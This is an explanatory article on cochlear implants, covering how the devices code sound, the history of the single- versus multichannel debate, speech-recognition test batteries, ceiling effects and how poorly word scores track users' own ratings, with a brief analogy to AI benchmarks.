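# Cochlear implant outcome measures, what users valued, and lessons for AI benchmarks

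## What does a cochlear implant do, and how is its success tested?

A cochlear implant is a surgically placed device that turns sound into electrical pulses that stimulate the auditory nerve. It serves people with severe or profound deafness. Hair cells in the cochlea, the coiled chamber of the inner ear, normally turn vibration into nerve signals, but in most of these people they no longer work. A hearing aid makes sound louder but still depends on hair cells, while an implant bypasses them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first approved implants for adults in the mid-1980s. By December 2019 surgeons had implanted about 736,900 devices worldwide, according to NIDCD, the US government's research institute for deafness. *Celebrating the one millionth cochlear implant* (2022) marked the total reaching one million.

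A cochlear implant does not restore normal hearing. Some users can talk on the telephone without lip-reading, while others with similar hardware benefit far less. Clinics and researchers have mostly judged the results by a speech recognition score, the percentage of recorded words or sentences that a listener repeats correctly under set conditions.

### From microphone to nerve

The visible part of an implant sits behind the ear and holds a microphone and a small computer, the speech processor. *A deep learning framework for understanding cochlear implants* (Banerjee, Saddler and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps that current commercial devices share.

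A cochlear implant's processor filters sound into frequency bands, one for each electrode. In the word "shoe", the hiss of "sh" falls mostly in the high bands and the vowel mostly in the low ones. Within each band, the processor keeps the slow rise and fall in loudness, called the envelope, and discards most of the rapid vibration, called the fine structure.

The processor also has to compress the envelope, because the range between too soft and too loud is very narrow in electrical hearing. The strongest comfortable current is often only about ten times the weakest audible one, and an audiologist has to find these limits for each patient. The compressed envelope then controls the strength of a steady train of pulses. A wireless link carries the pattern to a receiver under the scalp, which drives a row of electrodes inside the cochlea. The electrodes fire in rapid rotation because simultaneous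 currents would interfere with one another.

Different places along the cochlea respond to different frequencies. Başkent, Gaudrain and colleagues (2016), in *Perception and Psychoacoustics of Speech in Cochlear Implant Users*, describe how modern implants follow the same layout, sending low frequencies to the far end and high frequencies to the end nearest the middle ear. A frequency band and the electrode it feeds make up a channel. Early implants had a single channel. Modern ones have up to 22 electrodes, but only four to seven act independently, because current spreads through the fluid of the cochlea and neighbouring electrodes excite overlapping stretches of nerve. *A sound coding strategy based on a temporal masking model* takes the four-to-seven figure from an earlier review. Because of this overlap and the missing fine structure, implants convey little information about pitch, which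 impairs the perception of music much more than speech.

### Why envelopes are enough for words in quiet

*Speech Recognition with Primarily Temporal Cues* (Shannon, Zeng and colleagues, 1995) is the classic demonstration that people can understand speech from surprisingly little information. Eight people with normal hearing heard speech reduced in roughly the way an implant reduces it. Software split each recording into one to four frequency bands, extracted the envelope of each band, and used it to control the loudness of a hissing noise that covered the same frequencies. The listeners heard only the combined noises. With three bands, they correctly repeated about 90% of the words in simple sentences.

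The researchers also varied how quickly the envelopes could change. Removing fluctuations faster than 50 per second did not measurably lower scores compared with keeping those up to 500 per second. Removing fluctuations faster than 16 per second lowered scores for consonants and sentences, but not for vowels. So most of what a listener needs to understand speech in quiet lies in fairly slow changes of loudness across a handful of bands.

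The listeners' mistakes with consonants help explain why. Two bands carried more than 90% of the information about voicing, which separates "z" from "s", and about manner, which separates the burst of "p" from the hiss of "s". Listeners had more trouble with place of articulation, which separates "p", "t" and "k". It depends on frequency, and they kept getting better at identifying it as the researchers added bands. A listener who cannot tell "p" from "t" can often work out the word from the rest of the sentence.

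These conditions were favourable because the listeners had healthy ears and eight to ten hours of practice, the sentences were easy to moderately hard, and no other sound competed with the voice. Başkent and colleagues reviewed two further decades of research and judged that a few envelopes are enough for basic understanding, but seem not to be enough for following a voice against noise or other talkers, or for hearing the emotion in it. A test of speech in quiet therefore measures an implant in the conditions where it works best.

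### A session in the test booth

US clinics share a procedure for this testing, the Minimum Speech Test Battery. The Institute of Cochlear Implant Training (ICIT) publishes the recordings and score sheets for the battery's third version, from 2024. *Evolving perspectives on speech perception assessment in adults with cochlear implants* (Shafiro, Moberly and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The patient sits facing a loudspeaker in a sound-treated booth, wearing a carefully adjusted hearing aid before surgery or the implant afterward. A recorded voice speaks one word at a time at 60 decibels, about the level of ordinary conversation. The patient repeats each word, and the audiologist marks it right or wrong.

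The words come from the consonant–nucleus–consonant (CNC) lists. Each word is a single syllable with that structure, such as "boat" or "chin". Every list has about the same mix of speech sounds as English, so the lists should be about equally hard. The standard set has ten lists of 50 words, which makes each word worth two percentage points. Testers can use a different list each time so that remembered words don't affect the score. In *A Preliminary Study of the Effects of Attentive Music Listening*, the researchers gave each implant user one list before a course of training and a different one after it.

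A sentence test works in much the same way. The one usually used in the United States is AzBio, named after Arizona Biomedical. Its sentences are four to twelve words long, spoken in a conversational style by two men and two women, and they give few clues that would let a listener guess a missing word. The score is the percentage of all words repeated correctly, so a patient who repeats half the words in every sentence scores 50%, whether or not they understood any of the sentences.

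Both are open-set tests, in which listeners repeat what they heard without a list of answers to choose from. Guessing at a CNC word scores close to nothing, so a score of 40% reflects a good deal of real hearing. When Shannon and colleagues tested vowels, by contrast, listeners picked from a set of eight and would have scored 12.5% by guessing alone.

To make the sentences harder, the audiologist adds babble, a recording of ten people talking at once. The signal-to-noise ratio states how much louder the speech is than the noise, in decibels (dB). It is ten times the base-ten logarithm of the speech power divided by the noise power:

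SNR = 10 × log₁₀(speech power ÷ noise power)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, the speech and the noise have equal power. At +5 dB the speech has a little over three times the power of the noise, and at +10 dB it has ten times. The ratio in decibels is the speech level minus the noise level. The Vanderbilt clinic that Lin, Thornton and colleagues (2026) describe in *Baseline Differences in Cochlear Implant Candidates* plays speech at 65 dB and babble at 60 dB, which gives +5 dB. The national script recommends +10 dB before surgery and leaves the use of +5 dB to the clinician's judgement.

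Researchers can also fix the score and find the signal-to-noise ratio at which a listener reaches it. Banerjee and colleagues did this with artificial neural networks they had trained to recognise words from simulated nerve signals. To get half the words right, networks trained on implant signals needed a ratio 7.9 dB higher than networks trained on signals from a normal ear, or about six times as much speech power for the same noise. The best human implant users came close to the networks' performance, which suggests that much of the remaining gap comes from the signal and that practice alone will not close it.

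A speech test has a ceiling effect when so many people score near the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish between them or show much benefit from a better implant. For example, two patients might both repeat 99% of simple sentences in quiet, though only one can follow conversation at a family dinner. Clinics replaced one older set of sentences with harder ones for this reason. Tests of isolated one-syllable words leave more room for scores to improve, because listeners can't use context to guess the word. *Cochlear Implantation Outcomes in Adults*, a review of 201 studies published up to 2018, found that three quarters of adult users scored above 42% on words and above 60% on sentences in quiet.

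### Comparing scores with what users report

The third version of the test battery is the first to include questionnaires. FDA's *Patient Focused Drug Development Glossary* separates performance outcomes, which come from tasks such as repeating words, from patient-reported outcomes, which come from the patient. A patient-reported outcome measure is a standardised questionnaire in which patients rate their own functioning or well-being. The battery recommends a short form of the Speech, Spatial and Qualities of Hearing Scale, which has twelve items that patients rate from 0 to 10. It also recommends a ten-item questionnaire from the Cochlear Implant Quality of Life (CIQOL) family, which researchers built from focus groups and surveys of adult users. The full CIQOL profile has 35 items in six areas, including communication, entertainment, listening effort and social functioning, with each area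 scored from 0 to 100.

To test whether the people who repeat the most words also rate their hearing highest, researchers usually calculate a correlation, written r. They work out how far above or below the group's average each person's speech score is, in standard deviations (a measure of spread), and do the same with the rating. They then multiply each person's two figures together and average the products. The result lies between −1 and +1. At +1, the two measures rise together along a straight line, and at 0, a straight line doesn't help predict one from the other.

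The square of r is the share of the variation in ratings that speech scores explain. In these units, the best straight-line guess at a person's rating is r times their speech score, so the guesses have a variance of r², while the ratings themselves have a variance of 1. Lin and colleagues quote an r of roughly 0.24 from a 2018 analysis comparing word recognition in noise with CIQOL scores. Squaring 0.24 gives 0.058, so speech scores explain about 6% of the variation in ratings. Knowing a user's speech score would reduce the typical error in guessing their rating by only about 3%.

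"Explained" is a statistical term here and does not imply causation. A low r can also result from random error in either measure, and word lists have plenty of it. A patient who would get half of all such words right in the long run will, by chance, commonly score seven points higher or lower on a single list of 50. A ceiling effect also lowers r, because scores that barely vary leave little variation to correlate with another measure.

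### The measure and the thing wanted

A proxy measure is an easily measured stand-in for what one wants to know. Medicine has a formal version, the surrogate endpoint. *Surrogate Endpoint*, an ACRP glossary entry for clinical researchers, defines it as a measure that researchers use in place of checking directly whether patients feel better, function better or live longer. Researchers expect the substitute to predict the benefit, but it is not the benefit itself. Blood pressure, for example, is a surrogate for strokes.

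Word scores don't fit the definition neatly. Repeating words is itself a kind of functioning, and the FDA's glossary lists performance tests among the legitimate ways to assess functioning. A CNC score directly measures how well someone recognises isolated words in quiet. It needs justification only when it is used as a proxy for the many other abilities that matter, such as keeping up in a meeting or enjoying the sound of a grandchild's voice.

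The defence would have to establish construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. This differs from reliability, which is whether a test gives the same result twice. The National Academies' *Evaluating Hearing Loss for Individuals with Cochlear Implants* (2021) reports a search for evidence of both for more than a dozen speech tests. The search found many papers on reliability. For example, on one set of 50-word lists much like the CNC lists, second scores were always within ten percentage points of the first. The report says the search found no published literature on validity. That slightly overstates the gap, because the same chapter mentions a 1966 comparison in which scores on an older set of sentences closely tracked understanding of continuous speech. This is still thin support for tests that help decide who receives surgery.

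Lin and colleagues give one reason why a valid test might miss what patients experience. People rely largely on their better ear in daily life, but the decision to operate is based on the worse one. Among 68 adults being assessed for a first implant, word scores in the ear due for surgery had no significant association with how patients rated their hearing or quality of life, while scores in the other ear had a moderate one.

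*Looking Beyond Speech Recognition to Evaluate Cochlear Implants* (Acoustical Society of America, October 2025) reports that cochlear implants were still generally judged by speech recognition, usually without considering sound quality. How did one ability, measured in a quiet booth, become the measure of the whole device's success, and how far have users since corrected this? AI developers now face a similar problem with benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks and scoring rules they use to compare systems. A benchmark score may be as repeatable as a score on the CNC word test, but how much it captures of what users care about is an open question.

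## How did recognising speech become the measure of success?

In the 1960s and 1970s, few people expected a cochlear implant to let its user follow a conversation by ear. Surgeons offered the operation to adults who heard nothing useful even with the strongest hearing aid, and it was unclear whether electric current in the cochlea would help them. Shafiro and colleagues write that awareness of speech and everyday sounds was then enough to show promise. By about 1990, researchers were ranking devices by how many words users could repeat without seeing the speaker's face. In the intervening years, rival groups built two kinds of implant and disagreed about how to judge them.

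### House's single-channel device

William House, an ear surgeon in Los Angeles, had placed electrodes in two deaf patients for short trials by 1961. He and the engineer Jack Urban then developed a system for long-term use. The first take-home version, in 1972, had a wearable processor and a single electrode.

Many scientists were openly hostile. Hearing Review's *Cochlear implants for children mark their 25th anniversary* (2005) lists their objections. Some predicted that one electrode would produce only a buzz like Morse code. Others feared that an ear infection would spread along the electrode and cause meningitis, or wanted animal experiments first because constant stimulation might destroy the nerve. House thought animal experiments could reveal little about a device meant to give access to speech. The Deaf Culture movement, whose members see deafness as an identity, not a defect, objected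 to the device itself.

House (1976), in *Cochlear implants*, called "the full comprehension of discriminable speech" the ultimate goal and admitted that it was still out of reach. He believed that lesser benefits, such as hearing a doorbell, justified surgery in the meantime, and his patients mostly behaved as if they agreed. By mid-1981, 178 people had received the device, and only 16 had chosen not to use it regularly. The count came from House's own team, and people who have had an operation have a motive to keep using the device. Still, few people would wear a processor on their body every day if it gave them no benefit.

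### The Bilger evaluation

At a 1973 conference at the University of California at San Francisco (UCSF), researchers called for independent testing and proposed systematic comparisons between implants and their main substitutes: hearing aids, visual aids, and devices that turn sound into vibration on the skin. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had supported the conference, then invited laboratories to propose ways of evaluating people who already had implants. Robert Bilger's group at the University of Pittsburgh won the contract in 1975, according to Garud and Ahlstrom's *Technology assessment* (1997).

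Bilger found that nobody had systematic performance data that would allow comparisons. He described much of the developers' evidence as anecdotal because it consisted mainly of patients' own accounts. His group tested 13 patients with single-channel devices, eleven from House's programme and two from Robin Michelson's at UCSF.

Bilger and Hopkinson (1977), in *Hearing Performance with the Auditory Prosthesis*, reported that 12 of the 13 implant users, with their implants on, responded to bands of noise at 35 to 65 dB, levels typical of everyday life. They could tell that someone was speaking but could not understand the words. The implants seemed to help them identify common environmental sounds and read lips, at least on the tests the researchers used.

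A single-channel implant helps with lipreading because it can convey when the voice starts and the rhythm of a sentence. "Pat" and "bat", for example, look the same on the lips and differ mainly in when the voice starts. Loeb (1985), in *Single and Multichannel Cochlear Prostheses*, pointed out that lipreading lacks these cues. Loeb worked on neural prostheses at NIH and favoured multichannel designs, so this was not a partisan defence of House's device.

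Supporters and critics could both use the results. ENTtoday's *Milestones in development of cochlear implant technology* credits the evaluation with lending implants credibility and bringing in NIH research money. House was somewhat bitter about it in a 2000 interview with AudiologyOnline. He said that NIH had accepted that implants worked but had recommended multichannel devices, and that "Their recommendation was entirely based on theory." His complaint had some merit, because all 13 patients had single-channel implants. The evaluation could show what one channel failed to do, but not that several would do better.

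Bilger complained about anecdotes, and he had good reason to distrust testimony that a device's developers had gathered from their own patients. But those accounts were also the main source of information about patients' lives outside the laboratory. Researchers could have responded by collecting them more rigorously, with standard questions and independent interviewers. They mostly worked on better listening tests instead.

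### One channel or many

The theory House complained about was fairly strong. Loeb explained that a nerve fibre cannot keep firing faster than about 300 times a second. One electrode excites one group of fibres, so raising the frequency of the current much above 300 Hz does little to raise the pitch a patient hears. A single channel can therefore carry changes in loudness and the low-frequency part of speech, but understanding speech requires a range of roughly 300 to 3,000 Hz.

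Dividing that range into strips 300 Hz wide gives about ten channels. But speech is redundant, and remains quite intelligible when engineers rebuild it from six or eight single frequencies. If each channel could follow a moving frequency, about four might be enough. Loeb concluded that an implant needed at least four channels and should have no more than about ten, because the cochlea has no room for more that are reasonably independent. In the later experiment by Shannon and colleagues, hearing listeners understood simple sentences through three bands, which suggests that Loeb's minimum was slightly too high.

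The Nucleus implant followed this reasoning. Graeme Clark's group in Melbourne built a prototype with 20 electrodes by 1978, which the company Cochlear developed into a product. The surgeon threads a long row of electrodes deep into the cochlea to make use of its frequency layout.

House's electrode went only a short way into the cochlea. In the AllHear, a later device whose implanted part House had changed little from the original, it reached 6 mm into a spiral about 35 mm long. Loeb agreed that surgeons had no compelling reason to insert a single-channel electrode deeper. The inner ear is delicate, damage is irreversible, and a patient might later want a multichannel device. House and Urban had also kept the range of frequencies narrow, from about 250 to 2,700 Hz, because they feared that too much stimulation would harm the ear or the nerve.

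The single-channel device was simple and reliable, and it spared more of the cochlea. The multichannel device had a longer electrode and more complicated electronics, but it gave patients a chance of understanding speech. How worthwhile the trade-off looked depended on how high that chance was and how much a patient gained from sound awareness and lipreading alone.

### How tests come to confirm beliefs

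*A Socio-Cognitive Model of Technology Evolution* (Garud and Rappa, 1994) uses the history of cochlear implants to illustrate how researchers in a new field come to agree on what counts as progress. Its model links researchers' beliefs about what is feasible, the devices they build, and the routines they use to evaluate those devices.

Researchers' beliefs affect the implants they design. Those who think that speech understanding is a distant prospect and that damage to the cochlea is the immediate danger will build a short single electrode, while those who think that the brain needs different frequencies delivered at different places along the cochlea will build a long array.

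The type of implant then influences which test developers choose. They can show what a single-channel implant does by checking whether users notice a knock at the door, or lipread better with the implant on. Those users would score near zero on a test of recognising words without lipreading, so developers couldn't tell whether the latest version had improved. That test is the natural one for a multichannel implant, because it shows what the extra channels add.

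Finally, the test results reinforce the belief behind the test, a step Garud and Rappa call inversion. Researchers design a routine to judge a particular device, get good results, and take the results as evidence that they were right about what mattered. They begin to see claims from researchers who use other routines as noise.

Garud and Rappa describe institutionalisation as a field-wide process in which researchers settle on one set of routines and apply it to every design, including those developed with different routines. The shared routines then guide what people build next.

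The model helps explain why Bilger called one side's evidence anecdote and House called the other side's evidence theory. It fits House less well. By his own account, he started with five or six electrodes and moved to one because of his clinical results, so his device shaped his beliefs at least as much as his beliefs shaped the device. He also shared the other camp's ultimate goal. Much of the disagreement was about how soon implants could let people understand speech and what to offer deaf people until then. Garud and Rappa studied only one technology, so their work can show how such a cycle runs but not how common it is.

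### A shared set of tests

Researchers began developing a common set of tests, the Minimum Auditory Capability (MAC) battery, in 1976 and revised it over the next decade. Ordinary hearing tests were of little use, as the surgeon Richard Miyamoto, who presented evidence on House's device to the FDA, recalled in Henkel (2013), *History of the Cochlear Implant*: "We weren't making them normal, so we could not use regular tests of hearing." Existing lists of one-syllable words were too hard for many implant users. Those lists drew on material that researchers used in the Second World War to improve telecommunications equipment.

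The MAC battery had 14 tests, 13 that relied on hearing alone and one of lipreading. The hearing tests ranged in difficulty from telling speech from noise to recognising words with varying amounts of context. Some dealt with the melody of speech, such as whether a sentence was a question or a statement, or which word was stressed. Only one hearing test, on familiar environmental sounds, did not concern speech. The whole battery took two to three hours, so clinics seldom ran all of it.

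The battery showed that many people with multichannel implants could detect tones at levels in or near the normal range, but most of them still struggled to understand speech without seeing the speaker, especially in noise. Testing detection alone would have made the implants look much better than they were. Bilger's patients had shown the same gap earlier. Of the 13, 12 could hear sounds at everyday levels, but none could understand speech.

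### Approval, comparison and consensus

In 1984, awareness of sound was still enough benefit for the FDA to approve a cochlear implant. It approved House's implant, made by 3M, on 26 November, according to the agency record in Innolitics' *3M BRAND COCHLEAR IMPLANT SYSTEM/HOUSE DESIGN*. A week later, The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1984) described the benefit as hearing "sirens, car horns, and doorbells, as well as human voices". An FDA official estimated that the implant could help 60,000 to 200,000 Americans.

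The agency had already received the rival application, for the Nucleus, in May 1984, and it approved the device on 31 October 1985, according to beudamed's *Implant, Cochlear*. Loeb wrote that year that the question had changed from "will it work?" to "how well can it be made to work?" He argued that researchers could not exchange meaningful results until they had widely available tests similar to the MAC battery.

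The University of Iowa did much of this comparison. Bruce Gantz, a surgeon there who had trained with House, wanted to make it a centre for testing different devices. Tyler and colleagues gave the same tests to 54 adults who had become deaf after learning to speak and had used one of five implants for at least nine months. Fifteen had single-channel devices, from Los Angeles or Vienna, and 39 had multichannel devices, from Melbourne, Utah or San Francisco. Most of the multichannel users understood some speech by ear alone. They also recognised more environmental sounds than the single-channel users and got more help with lipreading.

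These last two results are the best evidence that the multichannel devices were better. Supporters of the single-channel device had claimed environmental sounds and lipreading as its benefits, so the outcome did not depend on choosing tests that favoured multichannel devices. The comparison was not randomised, and patients who received different devices at different centres may have differed in other ways. It also included only four users of the Vienna device and two of the San Francisco one, so it is weak evidence about either device individually.

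*Auditory consonant and word recognition skills of cochlear implant users* shows roughly how large the gap in speech recognition was. On a 14-consonant test, where guessing would give about 7%, users of the single-channel House and Vienna devices averaged 11% and 19%. Users of the multichannel Nucleus device averaged 34%, and users of the Symbion, a multichannel device from Utah, averaged 41%. On sentences, every single-channel user scored zero, while the Nucleus and Symbion groups averaged 32% and 35% of words. The Symbion scores ranged from 0 to 92%, so even a patient choosing a multichannel implant could not count on understanding speech.

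In *Cochlear implant comparisons*, Gantz and Tyler noted that others had described "spectacular performance" with single-channel devices, but among their own patients only users of the Melbourne implant recognised words in unfamiliar sentences. They called for recorded tests using material patients had not heard before, with no repeat presentations. Each rule removes a way to score well without hearing well. For instance, a live talker can slow down or stress a difficult word.

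Some multichannel devices also scored poorly under the same rules. *Performance of Some of the Better Cochlear-Implant Patients* (1989) independently checked claims of open-set word recognition. Six users of the Chorimac, a French multichannel implant, averaged 2.5% on words and 0.7% on words in sentences, even though the study had sought out better patients. A strict speech test could distinguish multichannel designs that worked from those that only had multiple electrodes.

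In May 1988, an independent panel at an NIH consensus conference judged multichannel implants more likely to be effective than single-channel ones. It also estimated that about one user in twenty could carry on a normal conversation without lipreading. Most users, then, could still understand speech by ear alone only partly or not at all, and much of the implant's everyday value must have come from the older benefits. A year later, Gantz, Tye-Murray and Tyler (1989) observed in *Word recognition performance with single-channel and multichannel cochlear implants* that the debate had moved from whether to implant deaf patients at all to which design was best.

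That was a narrower question than the one researchers asked in 1973, when they wanted to compare implants with hearing aids, vibrating devices and visual aids. Someone choosing between an implant and a vibrating device might ask which makes daily life easier, but choosing between two implants requires a measure on which they differ, and word recognition provided one.

Later evidence supported the panel's verdict. A randomised trial assigned 30 patients to the Nucleus, 30 to the Ineraid (the Utah device's trade name), and 20 to the Vienna implant, whose maker withdrew it before the group was full. Medtech Insight reported that the investigators combined 24 hearing tests into a single weighted score for each patient. According to *Cochlear Implants*, a report from the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association, large trials of this period found that multichannel implants performed better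 in adults deafened after learning to speak. *Single-channel to multichannel conversions in adult cochlear implant subjects*, by Rubinstein, Parkinson and colleagues, described six patients who had a single-channel implant replaced with a multichannel one in the same ear. All six improved substantially at recognising speech. The group was small, but each patient served as their own comparison, which removes the differences between people that had troubled the earlier studies.

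House never accepted the verdict, but he came to accept speech recognition as the test. When an interviewer asked him in 2000 how the single-channel AllHear compared with multichannel devices, he replied that its users did well at open-set speech and that a number of them could use the telephone proficiently, but he gave no scores. A quarter of a century earlier he had made his case on sound awareness. The change illustrates how speech recognition became institutionalised as the measure of success.

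### What early users named as benefits

The case for speech tests is strong so far. They were stricter than detection tests, caught exaggerated claims, and favoured a design that also did better on the older measures. Understanding speech is also an obvious thing for a deafened adult to want. In the Los Angeles Times' *New Implant Opens World of Sound for Deaf People*, a woman who lived with a deaf person said that losing "the little conversations back and forth" was what made life difficult.

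Two surveys from Iowa collected users' own views through open-ended questionnaires. Tyler and Kelsay (1990), in *Advantages and disadvantages reported by some of the better cochlear-implant patients*, surveyed 53 people with five kinds of implant. Tyler (1994), in *Advantages of disadvantages expected and reported by cochlear implant patients*, asked 41 people with multichannel devices what they expected before surgery and what they had experienced after 4 to 60 months of use. The table gives the percentage who named each kind of benefit.

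| Benefit | Tyler and Kelsay: reported | Tyler: expected before surgery | Tyler: reported after surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech with lipreading | 85% | 65% | 86% |
| Environmental sounds | 75% | 58% | 79% |
| Speech without lipreading | 64% | 49% | 56% |
| Psychological effects | 70% | 14% | 49% |
| Lifestyle and social effects | 42% | 42% | 40% |
| Their own speech | 32% | 5% | 14% |

Speech with the speaker's face in view comes first in every column. This broadly supports the researchers' choice of speech as the measure, but a word test in a booth leaves out the speaker's face. Environmental sounds come second, and speech by ear alone comes third or fourth. By this count, users most often named the same two benefits that Bilger's group had found in 1977.

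The percentages measure how many people mentioned a benefit, not how much they valued it. Someone might mention hearing doorbells but care far more about telephone calls with a daughter. The answers also depend on what the devices could do. Few people will list understanding speech without lipreading as a benefit if their implant doesn't provide it, and patients whose surgeons had warned them not to expect it may not have listed it beforehand. Nearly half of Tyler's patients expected it anyway, which suggests that it mattered a great deal to them. The surveys show that the researchers' goal covered only part of what users got from their implants, but they don't show that it was the wrong goal.

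Psychological benefits are the clearest example. Only 14% of Tyler's patients expected them, but 49% reported them. Neither a word list nor a survey given only before surgery could have measured this difference.

The tests also missed some of users' complaints. In the 1990 survey, 79% named the equipment as a disadvantage, far more than named any problem with speech. Nearly half listed environmental sounds among the drawbacks, although three quarters had listed them among the benefits. Tests of sound identification don't measure whether the listener wanted to hear the sound.

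The MAC battery took two or three hours, more than most clinics could spare, and they mostly kept its tests of recognising speech by ear. Shafiro and colleagues count the CNC word test among the parts that became lasting benchmarks, and it is still the test researchers cite most often for adult implant users. A similar word list from the original battery, NU6, fell out of common use. The profession's next standard set, the first Minimum Speech Test Battery of 1996, consisted of CNC words and simple sentences. It had no test of lipreading or environmental sounds, the two benefits users in both surveys had named most often.

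## Why did the tests fall behind the implants, above all in noise?

The simple sentences in the 1996 battery came from the Hearing in Noise Test (HINT), published in 1994. Despite the test's name, clinics mostly used it in quiet. Implants then improved, surgeons began to operate on people with more remaining hearing, and by 2008 many users could repeat nearly every sentence. The profession moved to harder sentences in 2011, but a US disability rule still depends on HINT.

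### A noise test used in quiet

HINT has 250 everyday sentences in 25 lists, all read by one man in a clear voice. The sentences average about five words and are at a first-grade reading level, so listeners can easily guess words they miss. Each list takes about two minutes.

The developers had designed the test to avoid ceiling effects. The tester kept the noise constant and made the speech quieter after each correct answer and louder after each mistake, so better listeners got a harder test. According to the National Academies, clinics dropped this procedure and played the sentences at one fixed level, usually with no noise. The 1996 battery's recommendations already included fixed levels, both in quiet and in a steady hiss with the same mix of frequencies as speech.

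Leaving out the noise made some sense at the time, because it would have left many scores close to zero. When the Social Security Administration later wrote HINT into its rules, it also specified testing in quiet. The National Academies explain that this was because implant users still understood very little in noise.

Clinics also used to play the speech louder. *The Evolution of Cochlear Implant Care* (2024), by the battery's publisher, ICIT, lists a move from 70 to 60 dB among the changes of the past two decades. A US government study in the 1970s measured a raised voice at 65 dB and a loud voice at 74 dB. A test at 70 dB therefore showed how well patients understood a voice between raised and loud in a silent room.

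### How a ceiling hides differences

Gifford and colleagues (2008), in *Speech recognition materials and ceiling effects*, tested 156 adult implant users who had become deaf after learning to speak, and 50 hearing-aid users, on both the old sentences and harder material. On HINT sentences in quiet, 28% of those tested scored 100%. On AzBio sentences, which are less predictable, only 0.7% did.

HINT scores also agreed poorly with the same people's scores on CNC words and on sentences in noise, while AzBio scores agreed with both much better. HINT's poor agreement is a more serious problem than its perfect scores, because a test with some perfect scores can still rank everybody else correctly.

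Shafiro and colleagues cite the same study as finding ceiling effects in as many as 71% of adult users. The larger figure probably includes people who scored near the maximum as well as those who reached it. The National Academies put the share of people "approaching or at the ceiling" on sentence tests at 49% to 71%.

A clinic that tests only in quiet can miss large differences between patients. Suppose Ruth repeats 98% of the words in simple sentences in quiet and Daniel repeats 99%. When the audiologist adds babble at a signal-to-noise ratio of +5 dB, Ruth's score falls to 70% and Daniel's to 35%. The difference in quiet slightly favors Daniel and could easily be chance, but Ruth understands twice as much in noise.

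The quiet test would also fail to detect an improvement. If a new microphone setting raised Daniel's score in noise from 35% to 55%, his score in quiet could rise by only one point. A manufacturer using the quiet test to compare two processors in users like Daniel might conclude that the processors were equally good.

The National Academies report that real users' average scores drop by 30 to 40 percentage points between quiet and noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of +5 dB. They also report that this is the most common ratio in restaurants, train stations and department stores. Ruth's 28-point drop is slightly smaller than average, and Daniel's 64-point drop is much larger.

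### Finding the noise level a listener can tolerate

A test at a fixed signal-to-noise ratio, such as +5 dB, can also have a ceiling or floor. A very good user may still score 95%, and a poor one 3%. Adaptive tests avoid this by adjusting the ratio until the listener reaches a set score.

HINT's original procedure is an example of a staircase, in which each correct answer makes the ratio one step worse and each mistake makes it one step better. If p is the listener's chance of repeating a sentence at the current ratio, the average change in the ratio after that sentence is

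average change = step × (1 − p) − step × p = step × (1 − 2p)

The ratio falls on average when p is above one half, which makes the test harder, and rises when p is below one half, which makes it easier. It therefore settles around the level at which the listener gets half the sentences right.

Suppose Daniel starts at +10 dB with steps of 2 dB. He correctly repeats the sentences at +10 and +8 but misses the one at +6. He gets the next one, at +8, and continues to alternate between +6 and +8. Testers average the levels at the last six to eight changes of direction, which here gives +7 dB. If Ruth settles at +3 dB, Daniel needs speech 4 dB louder than she does in the same noise, or about two and a half times the power.

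Clinics rarely use staircases because they take time and need special equipment and software. They can get a similar answer from recordings in which the noise increases in a fixed sequence. The threshold then comes from a formula:

threshold = i + d/2 − d × (number of words correct) ÷ w

Here i is the starting ratio, d is the size of each step and w is the number of scored words at each step. For example, an invented test might have five scored words at each of +20, +15, +10, +5 and 0 dB. A listener who repeats 5, 5, 3, 2 and 0 of them has 15 correct, and the formula gives 20 + 2.5 − 15 = 7.5 dB. This result is sensible because the listener scored 60% at +10 dB and 40% at +5 dB.

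### The batteries of 2011 and 2024

The second version of the battery included the Bamford-Kowal-Bench Speech-in-Noise test (BKB-SIN), which works on this principle. A man reads sentences at a constant level while four-voice babble gets louder in 3 dB steps, and the score is the signal-to-noise ratio at which the patient repeats half the key words. The clinician can subtract the score for people with normal hearing to get the "SNR loss".

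| Version | Words | Sentences | Conditions for sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | CNC | HINT | Quiet, or steady speech-like noise |
| 2011 | CNC | AzBio and BKB-SIN | AzBio in quiet or in ten-talker babble, typically at +10 or +5 dB; BKB-SIN in babble that gets louder |
| 2024 | CNC, now the main test for candidacy | AzBio | Ten-talker babble at +10 dB; quiet or +5 dB where useful |

The 2011 version used harder sentences and realistic noise to avoid HINT's ceiling. But it left clinicians to choose between quiet, +10 dB and +5 dB, and many picked a ratio to suit the patient. This kept individual scores away from the ceiling but made results harder to compare between clinics, because a listener who scores 60% at +5 dB understands speech in noise much better than one who scores 60% at +10 dB.

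In 2022 ICIT recruited a panel of specialists to write a third version of the test battery, using a modified Delphi process in which experts answer questions in rounds until they agree. The panel made CNC words in quiet the main test for candidacy, meaning whether a person's test results and medical conditions qualify them for an implant or for coverage of its cost. Sentences in noise provide supporting information. ICIT's *MSTB-3 Suite* supplies recordings of only two speech tests, CNC and AzBio, so the 2024 battery no longer includes a test that finds a patient's threshold in noise.

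The CNC word list dates from around 1960, but it can still fix a ceiling effect because implant users average well below its maximum score. The National Academies summarise several studies in which adults who received two implants at once averaged 90% on HINT sentences in quiet within about a year, but only 60% on CNC words.

ICIT also argues that sentence scores depend more on memory and other mental abilities, while single words test more directly how well the ear tells sounds apart. That is a good reason to use single words when deciding on surgery, since an implant can improve the signal from the ear but not the patient's memory. It is a weaker reason to use them to judge the result, because people in conversation use memory and context and rarely listen to unconnected words in a silent booth.

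The panel also had to allow for people who are deaf in one ear but hear well with the other, because the FDA approved an implant for them in 2019. These patients often score near the maximum before surgery when tested with both ears, so the battery tests the deaf ear separately. The panel also suggests playing sentences from the front and babble from the side of the good ear. The patient then has to rely on the deaf ear, as at a dinner table with a noisy neighbour on the good side.

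Three implant manufacturers, Advanced Bionics, Cochlear and MED-EL, issued the 2011 version of the test battery, and Cochlear's *What's new with the MSTB-3?* acknowledges that the same three paid for the 2024 version. They have an interest in qualifying more patients for implants, and harder test conditions qualify more. But the panel's arguments for the changes hold up, and the evidence on HINT's ceiling would have justified replacing it whoever paid.

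### What tests in noise still leave out

Most booth tests play the speech and the noise from the same loudspeaker in front of the patient. In a restaurant, the noise comes from all around, and the voice a listener wants to hear may come from any side. The babble used in the tests is also fairly uniform, because ten people talking at once blur together. In a restaurant, a listener may also hear one person at the next table, whose words can be confused with the ones the listener is trying to follow.

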